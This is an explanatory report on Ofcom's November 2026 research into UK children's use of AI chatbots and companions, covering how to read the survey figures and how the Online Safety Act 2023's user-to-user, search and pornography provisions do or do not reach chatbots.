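# Ofcom's November 2026 research on children and AI chatbots, and how the UK Online Safety Act applies to AI companions

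## Ofcom, the Online Safety Act and the research of November 2026

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, is the UK's communications regulator. It oversees broadcasting, telephone and broadband networks, post and the radio spectrum, and under the Online Safety Act 2023 it also regulates certain online services. The Act requires those services to assess and reduce risks to their users, with stronger protection for children than for adults. On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published survey research on how people in the UK use AI chatbots, along with a discussion paper on AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, emotional support or romance. Ofcom's news release, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), takes its title from the main finding. The comparable share of adults is two thirds.

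Ofcom's November research describes what people do with chatbots, but companies' legal duties come from the Online Safety Act, which doesn't cover every chatbot. Anyone using the findings, whether to press a provider for changes or to decide what a school should allow, needs to distinguish them from what the law requires.

### The Act in outline

The *Online Safety Act 2023* became law on 26 October 2023. Its general purpose, set out in section 1, is to make regulated internet services safer for individuals in the UK. Providers must "identify, mitigate and manage the risks of harm" from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity harmful to children. The duties also aim to ensure that services are "safe by design" and respect users' privacy and freedom of expression.

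The Online Safety Act focuses more on services' systems than on single posts or messages. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, describes a framework under which services must put "systems and processes" in place to keep users safe. Someone who comes across harmful material should report it to the service first, and can then complain to Ofcom. Ofcom therefore cannot resolve individual complaints, but it uses them as evidence of whether a service is doing enough.

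The Act has twelve Parts, and most of what matters for chatbots sits in Parts 3, 5 and 7. Part 3 imposes duties of care on user-to-user services, where one user can encounter content that another user made, uploaded or shared, and on search services, which let people search more than one website or database. Under section 7 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, every regulated user-to-user service must:

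- assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, and act on that risk;
- give people a way to report content and to complain;
- take account of free expression and privacy;
- keep records of what it has done.

If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess the risks to them and protect them from legal but harmful material, such as content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Search services have similar duties, and some of the largest platforms have extra ones.

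Part 5 covers services that publish pornographic images, video or audio themselves. They must use highly effective age assurance, meaning age checks that meet Ofcom's standard for correctly telling whether a user is a child. Part 7 gives Ofcom its powers to demand information and enforce the Act.

These duties took effect in stages because Ofcom first had to write the codes and guidance that providers needed. The government's explainer, *Online Safety Act* (2025), sets out the sequence up to summer 2025, and Woodhouse brings it up to date.

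| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | Age checks for services that publish their own pornographic content |
| 17 March 2025 | Illegal content duties; providers had to finish their first risk assessments by the day before |
| July 2025 | Children's safety duties, including age checks; providers had until 24 July to assess the risks to children |
| Mid-2027 | Expected date for the whole Act to be in operation |

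Woodhouse gives the end of July 2025 as the start of the age assurance duties, as do most summaries. The January date still matters for AI companions, because a chatbot that generates pornographic images may come under Part 5. Section 9, on illegal content risk assessments, has been in force since 10 January 2024, but a separate schedule sets the timing of the assessments, and providers had until March 2025 to complete the first ones.

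Woodhouse reports that some critics say the Act threatens free expression, privacy and data security, while others say it is too weak, including on AI.

### Chatbots and companions

An AI chatbot is a service that uses an AI model to converse with users. A pupil who asks ChatGPT to explain a step in a maths problem is using one. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, emotional support, romance or sexual roleplay. On Replika, for example, users set up a character and return to it as they would to a friend or partner.

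The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, distinguishes AI companions from other chatbots by purpose, arguing that companions are "designed for attachment, not just engagement" (AIBM, 2025). This distinction works well enough for an app sold as a friend but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because people can use the same product as a companion or for other purposes, and switch between the two in a single sitting.

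*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by Children of the Digital Age, an online-safety education group that works with Irish schools, describes an invented but recognisable case. A pupil finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot's help and then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The conversation moves on to friendship and feeling left out, and the pupil is now using a study aid for reassurance without having switched apps or changed a setting. The group sensibly concludes that when a school approves a chatbot for vocabulary practice, it is not approving the roleplay that the same account may allow at home.

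Companies also blur this line in their marketing. In June 2026 the engineering standards body IEEE published a recommended practice on general-purpose AI that imitates empathy. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, by the chair of the group that wrote the recommendations, describes how companies market such AI as companions, but also as assistants, co-pilots and agents.

Ofcom explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act's rules cover a chatbot if it meets the definition of a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornographic content, or if it forms part of one. The Act as Parliament passed it in 2023 has no separate category for "chatbots" or "companions", so these labels don't determine a provider's duties. A companion app and a homework helper could have the same duties, or one could have duties and the other none.

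### What Ofcom published on 24 November 2026

The news release reported the survey results. Its summary line included the headline figure and stated that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. The next section covers how many do so and how reliable the numbers are.

Ofcom published the discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy: Understanding the emergence of AI companions in the digital age* (2026) with supporting evidence on how people in the UK engage with companions and what that could mean for online safety. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper covers risks beyond individual harmful messages.

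The paper follows from Ofcom's strategic approach to AI, published in June, in which Ofcom (2026) said it would examine what companions mean for online safety. It cited concerns that they might encourage unhealthy relationships with chatbots and "create harmful dependencies". Ofcom planned the work to complement separate research on how far people trust chatbots. Earlier discussion papers had covered deepfakes, the labelling of AI-generated content, and AI search tools.

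### Ofcom's different jobs

Much of the confusion about the November research arises because Ofcom enforces the law, writes the codes under it, studies the market and tries to educate the public. A headline that begins "Ofcom says" could refer to any of these roles.

Ofcom can investigate a provider and fine it. It can also ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from the provider or block access to it. Ofcom says it has "a bias against intervention" but will step in promptly where it must. It also describes its regulation as broadly technology-neutral, in that it looks at the outcome for users and not at whether a company used AI to produce it.

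Ofcom also writes codes of practice, which list measures that a provider can take to comply with a duty. A provider that follows those measures counts as complying. Before a code takes effect, Ofcom must consult the public on a draft, and the code must go before Parliament. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced strengthened rules under which sites and apps "must introduce more robust measures". The summary of the chatbot research, published eight days later, contains no such requirement.

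Section 63 of the Act requires Ofcom to report on content harmful to children at least every three years. It published the first of these reports, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October. Ofcom also does other research by choice. For example, it runs a technical laboratory that tests safety tools, and for one discussion paper its staff checked how easily watermarks can be removed from AI-generated images.

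The remaining job is media literacy, which means helping people to understand and judge what they see and use. Ofcom is studying how language affects trust in chatbots, including language that describes them as though they had human qualities, because little is known about how people perceive chatbots or decide when to believe them. One hoped-for result is better product design, but the research places no obligation on chatbot makers.

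### The legal weight of a survey or a discussion paper

Providers' duties come from the Act, and neither a survey nor a discussion paper can add to them. Even a code, which only sets out ways of meeting those duties, must first go through consultation and Parliament, and a discussion paper goes through neither. Ofcom said in *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), its paper on AI search tools, that the paper was not formal guidance and did not require providers to take any specific action. The paper also took no view on whether any particular tool was a regulated search service. *Artificial Intimacy* is the same kind of document, so a provider cannot be in breach of it, though ignoring it might be unwise.

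Research of this kind does not find a breach either, because survey respondents report their own behaviour. Their answers cannot show whether a particular company has carried out its risk assessment or whether its age checks work. Children of the Digital Age points out that such answers also do not establish that using AI caused anyone harm.

Ofcom has to investigate a named provider to find a breach, and it has opened an investigation into a companion service. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reported in January that Ofcom was looking into whether Novi Ltd had the age checks that the Act requires of sites with pornographic material. Novi's AI character service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. Ofcom would gather evidence and, if it saw a failure, issue a provisional decision to which the company could respond.

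According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of developments under the Act, Novi introduced age checks and Ofcom closed the case without deciding whether the company had complied. An investigation alone does not establish that a company broke the Act. Ofcom makes that finding in a confirmation decision, like the one it published in July 2026 against another company, First Time Videos LLC, for failing in its duties to keep children away from pornographic content. A journalist who wants to write that a chatbot provider has broken the Act should look for such a decision.

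Research has slow, indirect legal effects, partly through Ofcom's codes of practice. Ofcom reports that its work on deepfakes directly informed its draft code of practice on fraudulent advertising, so non-binding research can shape a later code that providers have to take seriously.

The research may also affect the risk assessments that regulated services must already carry out. Under section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a user-to-user service must consider who its users are and the different ways they use the service when it assesses its illegal content risks. It must also keep the assessment up to date, including when Ofcom makes a significant change to the relevant risk profile, which is Ofcom's published account of the risks of a given kind of service. The November survey is not a risk profile and does not trigger that duty. But a regulated provider whose assessment treats its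 chatbot purely as a homework tool will find that harder to defend now that Ofcom has reported children using chatbots for companionship.

### Where companions strain the Act

Parliament built the Act around content that users share with one another or find through a search. An AI companion writes its own replies to one person in private, so the Act may apply least to the conversations that worry people most.

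The law firm RPC, in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), concludes that many standalone chatbots, which one person uses alone with no live web search and no sharing, will fall outside the regime unless they can generate pornographic material. Even if a chatbot is inside the regime, its output may not be regulated. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, asks in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* whether the output of a chatbot that the provider itself controls is regulated content. Ofcom cannot close such gaps on its own because it can act only on harms that the Act covers, and it says that any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament.

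## How to read Ofcom's figures on children and chatbots

In August and September 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months. The figure for adults was 64%, a little under the "two thirds" in Ofcom's headline.

The other results cover only the children who had used a chatbot. Of these, 35% used one daily, 53% used one for schoolwork or homework, and 9% used one for company or someone to talk to. Children could give more than one reason, so the 53% and the 9% may overlap and can't simply be added together. The figures also don't show how many children talk to a chatbot for company every day. Most of the daily users may be pupils doing homework, and some of the 9% may have tried a chatbot for company only once.

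### Which children the 81% describes

Reports of the survey differ on which children the headline figure of 81% covers. *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, a summary from the telecoms news service Telecompaper, applies it to children aged 11 to 17. Children of the Digital Age applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17 and lists that group as the base under its chart of the result.

The difference matters because younger children tend to use chatbots less. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites Irish research by CyberSafeKids from September 2026, which found that 55% of primary pupils aged 8 to 12 used chatbots, compared with 76% of secondary pupils aged 12 to 15.

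The wider age range has better support because it matches the ages of the children Ofcom surveyed, and Ofcom's headline refers to "UK children" with no lower age limit. Telecompaper itself uses ages 8 to 17 for the companionship figure, so its "11" may be a mistake.

Some doubt remains. If British 8- to 10-year-olds use chatbots at the Irish primary rate of 55%, and there are equal numbers of children at each age, then about 92% of 11- to 17-year-olds would have to use them for the average across ages 8 to 17 to reach 81%. That is possible but high. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a UK poll for Vodafone in which 81% of 11- to 16-year-olds said they used chatbots. If Telecompaper is right, about 73% of all 8- to 17-year-olds would be users under the same assumptions.

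Ofcom's data tables would show the exact base. In late November, they had no separate entry among the 27 most recently updated items in *Research, statistics and data*, Ofcom's list of its publications. The list did include *Artificial Intimacy*, and Ofcom says that page links to the supporting evidence, so a journalist or official looking for the base can start there.

The restriction to internet users probably matters much less than the age range, because few 8- to 17-year-olds are likely to be offline altogether. Turner reports in *Ofcom Report Highlights AI, Harmful Content and Child Screen Use* that even among parents with a child between six months and two, 65% say their child goes online.

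### From chatbot users to all children online

Ofcom found that 9% of children who use chatbots use them for company. Because 81% of children online use chatbots, that is about 7% of all children online (9% of 81% is 7.3%). A headline saying that 9% of UK children use chatbots for company would therefore be wrong.

That calculation works only if both percentages cover the same ages, and reports differ on which ages the 81% covers. If it covers only 11- to 17-year-olds and the true share across the whole age range is nearer 73%, the companionship estimate is 6.6%, which still rounds to 7%.

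The same multiplication gives the other results. The margins in the table are rough 95% sampling margins, in percentage points.

| What children reported | Share of child chatbot users | Share of all children online |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot in the past six months | – | 81% (±1.7) |
| Use one daily | 35% (±2.3) | 28% (±2.0) |
| Use one for schoolwork or homework | 53% (±2.4) | 43% (±2.2) |
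| Use one for company or someone to talk to | 9% (±1.4) | 7% (±1.1) |

In a class of 30 pupils who all go online, about 24 would have used a chatbot in the past six months, eight or nine would use one daily and two would use one for company. These are averages across ages 8 to 17, and the numbers will differ between a class of 8-year-olds and a class of 17-year-olds.

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of children who answered. n is 2,004 for the 81%, assuming nearly all the children surveyed were online, and roughly 1,620 for the 9%, which covers only children who had used a chatbot. About 146 of those children said they used it for company.

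Weighting usually makes the margins of error wider. Researchers weight answers so that a sample matches the population. For example, the polling company Survation weighted by age, sex and region in a poll of teenagers described in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026). If a survey reaches too few 16-year-old boys, each one reached counts as more than one person, so the result depends more on a few individuals. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

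If, for illustration, half of Ofcom's sample had a weight of 1.5 and the other half a weight of 0.5, the 2,004 children would give about the same precision as 1,600 unweighted ones. The margin on the 81% would grow from ±1.7 to ±1.9 percentage points, and the margin on the 9% from ±1.4 to ±1.6. These changes are too small to affect the interpretation of the results.

Bias is a bigger worry than either margin. The formula assumes a random sample, and weighting corrects only for the characteristics researchers weight by. If families who take part in surveys are keener on technology than others, weighting by age and region won't remove the difference.

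Results for narrower age groups are less precise. If the sample was spread evenly across ages, it included about 400 children aged 16 and 17. If the survey found that 9% of the chatbot users in that group wanted company, the margin of error would be about ±3 percentage points, too wide to distinguish the result from 7% or 11% in another group of that size.

### Adults and companionship

The 17-point gap between children and adults is far too large to be a sampling accident, but it hides large differences among adults by age. In April 2026, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* reported that 54% of UK adults used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. The share was 79% among people aged 16 to 24 and 74% among those aged 25 to 34. Young adults therefore look much more like the children in the November survey than like older adults, and turning 18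 seems to make little difference to whether people use these tools.

The period a survey covers also affects its figures. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* puts weekly use at half of Britons. This is compatible with 64% of adults having used a chatbot in six months, because the longer period also includes people who tried one once and gave up.

The April research found that 12% of adult AI users used the tools for conversation, according to IBC, a media trade outlet. Since 54% of adults use AI tools, that is about 6.5% of all adults, close to the 7% of online children who use chatbots for company. But the two figures measure different things, conversation and company, so they don't show that adults and children are equally likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

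Carrigan (2026) makes this criticism of Ofcom's April report in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, calling it unhelpful to equate conversation with companionship. The report's interviews do include people who looked to AI for reassurance or support, such as a remote worker who spent the day typing with only a dog for company. But someone who talks through a holiday itinerary with ChatGPT is also having a conversation, and may have no interest in its company. Carrigan is right that the 12% figure can't be used to tell these two kinds of user apart.

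A broader question produces a much larger number. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed more than 2,000 adults and found that one in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). That is about five times the share implied by Ofcom's April figures. The institute's question covered voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as well as chatbots, and "social interaction" can include idle chat. Only one in 25 adults used AI for support or conversation every day.

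Savanta's *AI Polling* (2026) is the polling company's notice, dated 4 December, of a survey of UK adults for Ofcom. This survey may not be the source of the 64% figure published ten days earlier.

### How the wording changes the companionship figure

Surveys of children and young people vary just as widely. For its *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), the UK online safety organisation Internet Matters asked children who use chatbots about advice, friendship and having nobody else to talk to. The Vodafone poll asked whether a chatbot was like a friend. For *Me, myself and AI* (2025), the research institute Autonomy asked 18- to 24-year-olds specifically about AI companions.

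| Survey | Who the figure covers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026 | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Use it for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | Child chatbot users | Talk to it because they have no one else to speak with | 12% |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | Child chatbot users | Have sought advice from it | 23% |
| Vodafone, in The Star, February 2026 | Chatbot users aged 11–16 | Would describe it as like a friend | 31% |
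| Internet Matters, 2025 | Child chatbot users | Say chatting with it feels like talking to a friend | 35% |
| Autonomy, 2025 | People aged 18–24 | Have used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support | Two in five |
| Autonomy, 2025 | People aged 18–24 | Have interacted with an AI companion | Four in five |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Ofcom's 9% covers children who gave company as a reason for using a chatbot. The friendship questions measure something weaker, since a child who opens ChatGPT only for homework can still agree that it feels like a friend because its replies are warm and chatty. Asking whether a chatbot is like a friend may also suggest the idea to a child.

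Internet Matters' figure of 12% for children who use chatbots because they have nobody else to speak with is higher than Ofcom's 9% for those who want company. This is odd, because having nobody else to speak with sounds like a narrower reason and should attract fewer children. Differences in age range, sample and the list of possible answers could all explain the gap, and three points between two separate surveys is too small a difference to support a conclusion. Both surveys suggest that, when asked why they use chatbots, roughly one in ten child users say it is for company.

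Autonomy's finding that four in five young people have used an AI companion needs the most caution. Ofcom found that almost the same share of 16- to 24-year-olds, 79%, use any AI tool. Either nearly every young AI user has tried a companion or, more plausibly, Autonomy's survey counted general-purpose chatbots as companions. Only about half of those who had used a companion were regular users, and one in ten young people reported intimate or sexual interactions with one. That last figure is the most relevant to concerns about romantic or sexual roleplay, but it describes adults.

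Internet Matters also found that the share who said using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend was higher among vulnerable children, at 50%. This may be more useful to a school than any national average, because the pupils behind the average of two per class may be concentrated among those whom staff already have reason to look out for.

### Whether use is rising

In May 2026 Ofcom published research in which 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI. Six months later it reported 81%, but children's use almost certainly did not rise by 25 points in that time.

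The May figure was for children who "use AI", while the November figure was for those who had used a chatbot at any point in six months. A child who tried ChatGPT twice in the spring might say no to the first question and yes to the second. Survation's poll for the BBC shows how much this difference in wording can matter. Survation interviewed 2,087 teenagers aged 13 to 18 in July 2026, and Forrest reports that 60% of them "currently use" generative AI. Ofcom's figure was 21 points higher, even though it began its survey only weeks later and included 8-year-olds, who should be lighter users than teenagers.

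But wording doesn't explain every difference between the surveys. Of the AI users in Survation's poll, 23% used it daily or almost daily, while Ofcom found that 35% of child chatbot users used one daily. Survation's category is looser, so it should have included more children. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of teenager, which is another reason not to treat results from different surveys as a single trend.

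Older figures are also evidence against a sudden jump. The Independent's *Young people the biggest users of generative AI, Ofcom study shows* reports an earlier Ofcom study in which 79% of online 13- to 17-year-olds used generative AI, as did 40% of those aged 7 to 12. If children are spread evenly by age, that comes to about 60% of 8- to 17-year-olds, which is higher than the 56% of May 2026. The difference is more likely to come from Ofcom asking different questions than from children giving up AI.

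The companionship figures are even harder to compare. In May, 11% of children in the same age range reported using AI as a friend or conversation partner, according to Turner. November's figure was 9% of chatbot users, or 7% of all children. If the 11% is a share of all children, as Turner's wording implies, companionship use fell from 11% to 7%. If it is a share of AI users, it comes to about 6% of all children, and companionship use rose slightly. The two bases are easily confused in a news story, and even with the right base the comparison would be imperfect because the questions differed.

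Surveys that repeat a question give better evidence of growth. In Survation's polls for the BBC, the share of teenagers who had used AI for homework or coursework rose from 29% in 2023 to 51% in 2026. Ofcom's annual research on children also shows a rise, though a less steep one. Turner reported in 2025 that half of online 8- to 17-year-olds used AI tools, more than the year before, and the closest comparable figure, from May 2026, is 56%. The equivalent reports on adults found first that three in ten had used AI tools, then that 54% used them.

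More children are using AI than a few years ago, particularly for schoolwork. It is unknown whether more of them are using it for company. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes such a shift among adults, but this doesn't establish that the same is happening among children. If Ofcom asks the same age group its November questions again in 2027, with the same wording, it can begin to measure a trend.

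### What children's answers cannot show

Ofcom's survey records what children say they do, not whether it harms them. One child in the 9% might enjoy a made-up conversation with a pirate and feel no attachment to it, while another might confide in a chatbot every night instead of in a parent. Measuring psychological effects requires other methods, such as following the same people over time.

A survey can ask children about bad experiences, as Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, did. Its *Talking to machines* found that 20% of children who had used an AI assistant or companion had had potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions with it, and 32% had shared personal data or potentially sensitive information. These figures rely on children's own reports, and a child may not recognise a harmful exchange as one, but they are more useful to a safety regulator than a count of users.

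The 9% figure probably leaves out a good deal of emotional use, so it is better treated as a low estimate. Children of the Digital Age points out that a child seeking advice may not think of it as companionship. The pupil in the group's invented case, who moves from maths to a lost friendship, could truthfully report using the chatbot for homework and not mention company. Other children may be embarrassed to admit they wanted company, especially if a parent was nearby when they answered.

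Some children may not know which AI tools they have used. Turner reports that many children in Ofcom's May research did not appear to distinguish between different tools. Children's beliefs about the technology could also affect their answers. The *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* (2026) found that most teenagers believe AI systems used for companionship can think or understand. A child who believes this may describe an exchange as company when another child would describe the same exchange as looking something up.

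Daily use also doesn't measure how long conversations last. Two minutes on a French verb and two hours of roleplay both count as a day's use. Children in the Vodafone poll reported spending an average of 42 minutes a day chatting with AI, but people are poor at estimating their own screen time, and a few very heavy users can raise an average.

Ofcom also measures time by tracking children's devices. For *Children's passive online measurement report 2*, it recorded the websites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 used on their phones, tablets and computers. Tracking doesn't rely on memory, but it can't show why a child opened a chatbot, and it may miss a chatbot built into another app. A good study of companionship would need both kinds of evidence and ideally the conversations themselves, though collecting those would raise privacy problems.

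Finally, the percentages come from a survey of 2,004 children and cover chatbots as a group, so they don't show which products are risky. A service with few child users could be far more dangerous to them than one that most children use. Finding out requires testing the products. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced plans to set up fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds on social media and video-sharing services and observe what those services show them. It also announced separate research on AI chatbot services. Parents could learn something about particular apps from that work.

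## How to tell whether a chatbot or companion is covered by the Act

To find out whether the Act covers a chatbot, work through five questions about what the service does:

1. Does it have links with the UK? (sections 4 and 80)
2. Can its users encounter content from other users? (sections 3 and 55)
3. Does it search more than one website or database? (sections 3 and 229)
4. Can it produce pornographic images, video or audio? (sections 79 and 80)
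5. Does an exemption apply? (Schedules 1 and 9)

The Act covers a service if it has UK links, the answer to at least one of questions 2 to 4 is yes, and no exemption applies. If the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, the service must meet the duties in Part 3 on illegal content and the protection of children. If only the answer to question 4 is yes, the service must meet just the age-check duties in Part 5. A service of more than one type must meet the duties for each type, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

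Providers have to work out for themselves whether the Act covers their service, though Ofcom offers an online checker and takes queries about generative AI. Ofcom estimates that the Act could cover more than 100,000 services, so a provider can't assume its service isn't covered just because Ofcom has never contacted it.

Anyone complaining about something a chatbot wrote needs to establish that the Act covers the service and that it covers that particular reply.

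The definitions can change. On legislation.gov.uk, section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* includes changes up to 21 July 2026, Part 5 up to 6 June and Schedule 1 up to 14 August. According to the site, its editors have not yet applied some changes, so a provider should check the current wording before relying on a subsection.

### How Ofcom reads the definitions

In November 2024, Ofcom first explained how it would apply the Act to chatbots. Users of Character.AI, a platform where people build and talk to AI characters, had made chatbots imitating two dead teenagers. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023, and Molly Russell took her own life at 14 after viewing self-harm material online. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) mentioned both girls, along with an American teenager who died after developing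 a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

According to the letter, the Act covers a chatbot as a user-to-user service if people can share its output with other users, talk to it together in a group chat, or make their own chatbots available to others. A tool that gives live results from the internet is covered as a search service. A tool that can generate pornographic material needs age checks.

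In December 2025 Ofcom published its explainer, which approached the matter from the other side and listed three conditions that together put a chatbot outside the Act:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- it doesn't search multiple websites or databases when it replies;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot has to meet all three conditions. In a February update on its investigation into the social network X, Ofcom (2026) repeated the conditions and added that AI-generated content comes under Part 3 only if users share it with each other or someone encounters it in or through search results.

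These statements are Ofcom's interpretation, and a court could disagree. But Ofcom decides whom to investigate, so a provider that rejects its interpretation should have a good legal argument ready.

### Links with the UK

A service based abroad has UK links under section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is a target market. The Act doesn't define "significant", but Ofcom expects providers to be able to explain their judgement, especially if they decide that their UK user numbers are not significant. Ofcom also says that how a company designs, promotes or earns money from a service can make the UK a target market.

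Part 12 of the Act, *Interpretation and final provisions* (2024), contains the rules for counting users. Under section 227, an individual counts as a UK user if they are in the UK, whether or not they have registered. A companion site must therefore count UK visitors who chat without an account, though it can leave out its own staff and contractors when they use the service for work.

User-to-user and search services have a third possible link, which applies if people in the UK can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The harm must come from user-generated content or search content, so a provider may need to answer questions 2 and 3 before it can finish question 1.

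Part 5 has no equivalent harm test. If a foreign companion app makes sexual images for one user at a time, has a handful of UK users and does nothing to attract more, it probably has no UK links under Part 5, however harmful the images are. If the same app also had a public library of user-made characters that encouraged self-harm, the risk from those characters could bring it under Part 3.

### Content from other users

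Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one on which a user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. Section 236 defines both "content" and "encounter" broadly. Content is anything communicated by means of an internet service, publicly or privately, and encountering it means reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it.

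Under section 3, it also doesn't matter how much users share. The service only needs a feature that allows sharing, even if nobody has used it. A companion app where people spend nearly all their time in private chats is therefore a user-to-user service if it has a gallery where they can post those chats.

It also does not matter whether the user meant to share anything. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the example of Meta making users' conversations with its Meta AI chatbot public, which meant other users could encounter them. The firm notes that how much of that material is regulated content is a separate question.

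Some sharing features are harder to classify. A link that opens a conversation on the chatbot's own website probably makes the chatbot a user-to-user service, because the person who follows it is a user even without an account. Saving a picture and posting it on a different site probably doesn't, because other people don't encounter the picture on the chatbot's site. The picture becomes user-generated content on the site where it is posted.

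### When a bot's reply counts as user-generated content

Most Part 3 duties of a user-to-user service concern user-generated content. Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, this is content that a user generates, uploads or shares and that another user may encounter through the service. Section 55(4) has two rules for automated systems, referred to here as the tool rule and the bot rule.

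Under the Act, a user's content includes anything generated with "software or an automated tool applied by the user". A bot also counts as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting on the provider's behalf controls it.

A companion run by the provider therefore isn't a user under the bot rule. Its private replies aren't user-generated content under the tool rule either, because no other user can encounter them, even if the person typing is "applying" the companion as a tool. Ofcom reaches the same conclusion about one-to-one exchanges that involve no searching or sharing.

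Public replies are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks a social network's own chatbot to alter a photograph, and the chatbot posts the result publicly. The picture appears to be the provider's content under the bot rule, because the provider controls the account that posted it. But under the tool rule it appears to be the user's content, because the user generated it with an automated tool and others can encounter it.

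Taylor Wessing's analysis supports both sides. It says the tool rule depends on who applies a tool, not who controls it, but also that the output of a provider-controlled account is not user-generated content. The tool rule seems to fit better when a user's request determined the picture, because section 55(4)(a) has no exception for the provider's own tools. It fits less well when the provider's bot posts something nobody asked for.

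The argument matters less once a user reposts the picture, because section 55 covers content that users share as well as content they generate. Ofcom treats AI-generated material that users share the same as human-made material, regardless of where they made it.

### Characters that one user makes for others

A companion app that lets users publish characters for others to talk to is a user-to-user service, because a character's name, picture and written instructions can all be content that one user uploads and another encounters. Ofcom also says that any text, images or videos these "user chatbots" create are user-generated content.

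The letter doesn't fully explain the second conclusion. The provider's model writes the replies, usually to one person in private. If that person is the user applying the tool, the reply isn't user-generated content because no other user encounters it. Ofcom's reading works if the character's creator is the user applying the tool, because the person chatting is then "another user" who encounters the result. It also works if the character counts as a bot outside the provider's control.

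Ofcom has not said in the letter whether it relies on the bot rule or the tool rule, but the tool rule seems the stronger basis for its conclusion, with the creator treated as the person who applies the tool. Under the bot rule, a provider could reasonably object that it controls the bot because it runs the model, sets the filters and can delete any character. That objection has much less force under the tool rule, where control is not part of the test.

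As a result, similar conversations in the same app can differ in legal status. On Ofcom's reading, a chat with a character that another user published produces regulated content. A chat with one of the company's own characters, or with one the user made and kept private, probably doesn't. A child could move between all three without noticing any difference.

### Live search, and how much of the product it brings in

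Section 3 defines a search service as an internet service that "is, or includes, a search engine". Under section 229, a search engine lets a person search some or all websites or databases, but a tool that searches just one doesn't count. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own help pages is therefore not a search engine. A companion that looks up earlier conversations in one database of the user's chats probably isn't one either.

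Ofcom's letter refers to "live" internet results, but section 229 doesn't contain that word. A health chatbot that searches two separate databases could be a search engine even if it never searches the open web. A chatbot that relies entirely on what its model learned in training isn't searching, at least as Ofcom and the government describe it.

An assistant may also use another company's search engine. Under section 229(2), a service doesn't "include" a search engine if whoever controls the search engine controls no other part of the service. Taylor Wessing considers it unclear whether some AI services control the search function they rely on or are just customers of the company that does.

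Section 226 defines the operations of a search engine as those that enable users to make search requests and that generate the responses. An AI company that receives the question, decides what to look up and writes the answer arguably controls both, even if it buys the underlying index of web pages. Ofcom already treats DuckDuckGo and Ecosia as search services, although it says they buy their index from a larger search company. A chatbot that only sends its user to another company's search page would have a better case that it is not a search service.

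Because section 3 covers a service that "includes" a search engine, adding one makes the whole product a search service, though not every reply is search content. Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of search results as content presented "by operation of the search engine" in response to a user's search request. This can include an answer that the AI writes from what it finds, as well as copied web pages. But Ofcom says that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are not generally in scope unless they are pornographic or users can share them.

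Many assistants may be both search and user-to-user services, because they can look things up online and let users share the results. Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service with a public search engine as a "combined service". Under section 25, the search duties apply only to its search engine.

A single conversation can therefore contain both regulated and unregulated replies. If a pupil asks an assistant for local counselling services and it searches several websites, the answer is search content. If the pupil then says they feel lonely and the model replies without searching, that reply probably isn't search content. Ofcom's statements don't make clear whether a reply counts as search content if it draws on a search from several messages earlier, or mixes web results with the model's own advice.

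### Pornographic images, video and audio

Part 5 can apply to private conversations, which Part 3 generally doesn't cover. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornographic content that a provider publishes or displays, including through an automated tool that it makes available to users. This expressly includes material the tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see or hear it and "no matter for how short a time".

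Section 236 defines pornographic content as content that it is reasonable to assume was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. A sexual image that a companion sends during roleplay would normally meet that definition, but a medical diagram wouldn't.

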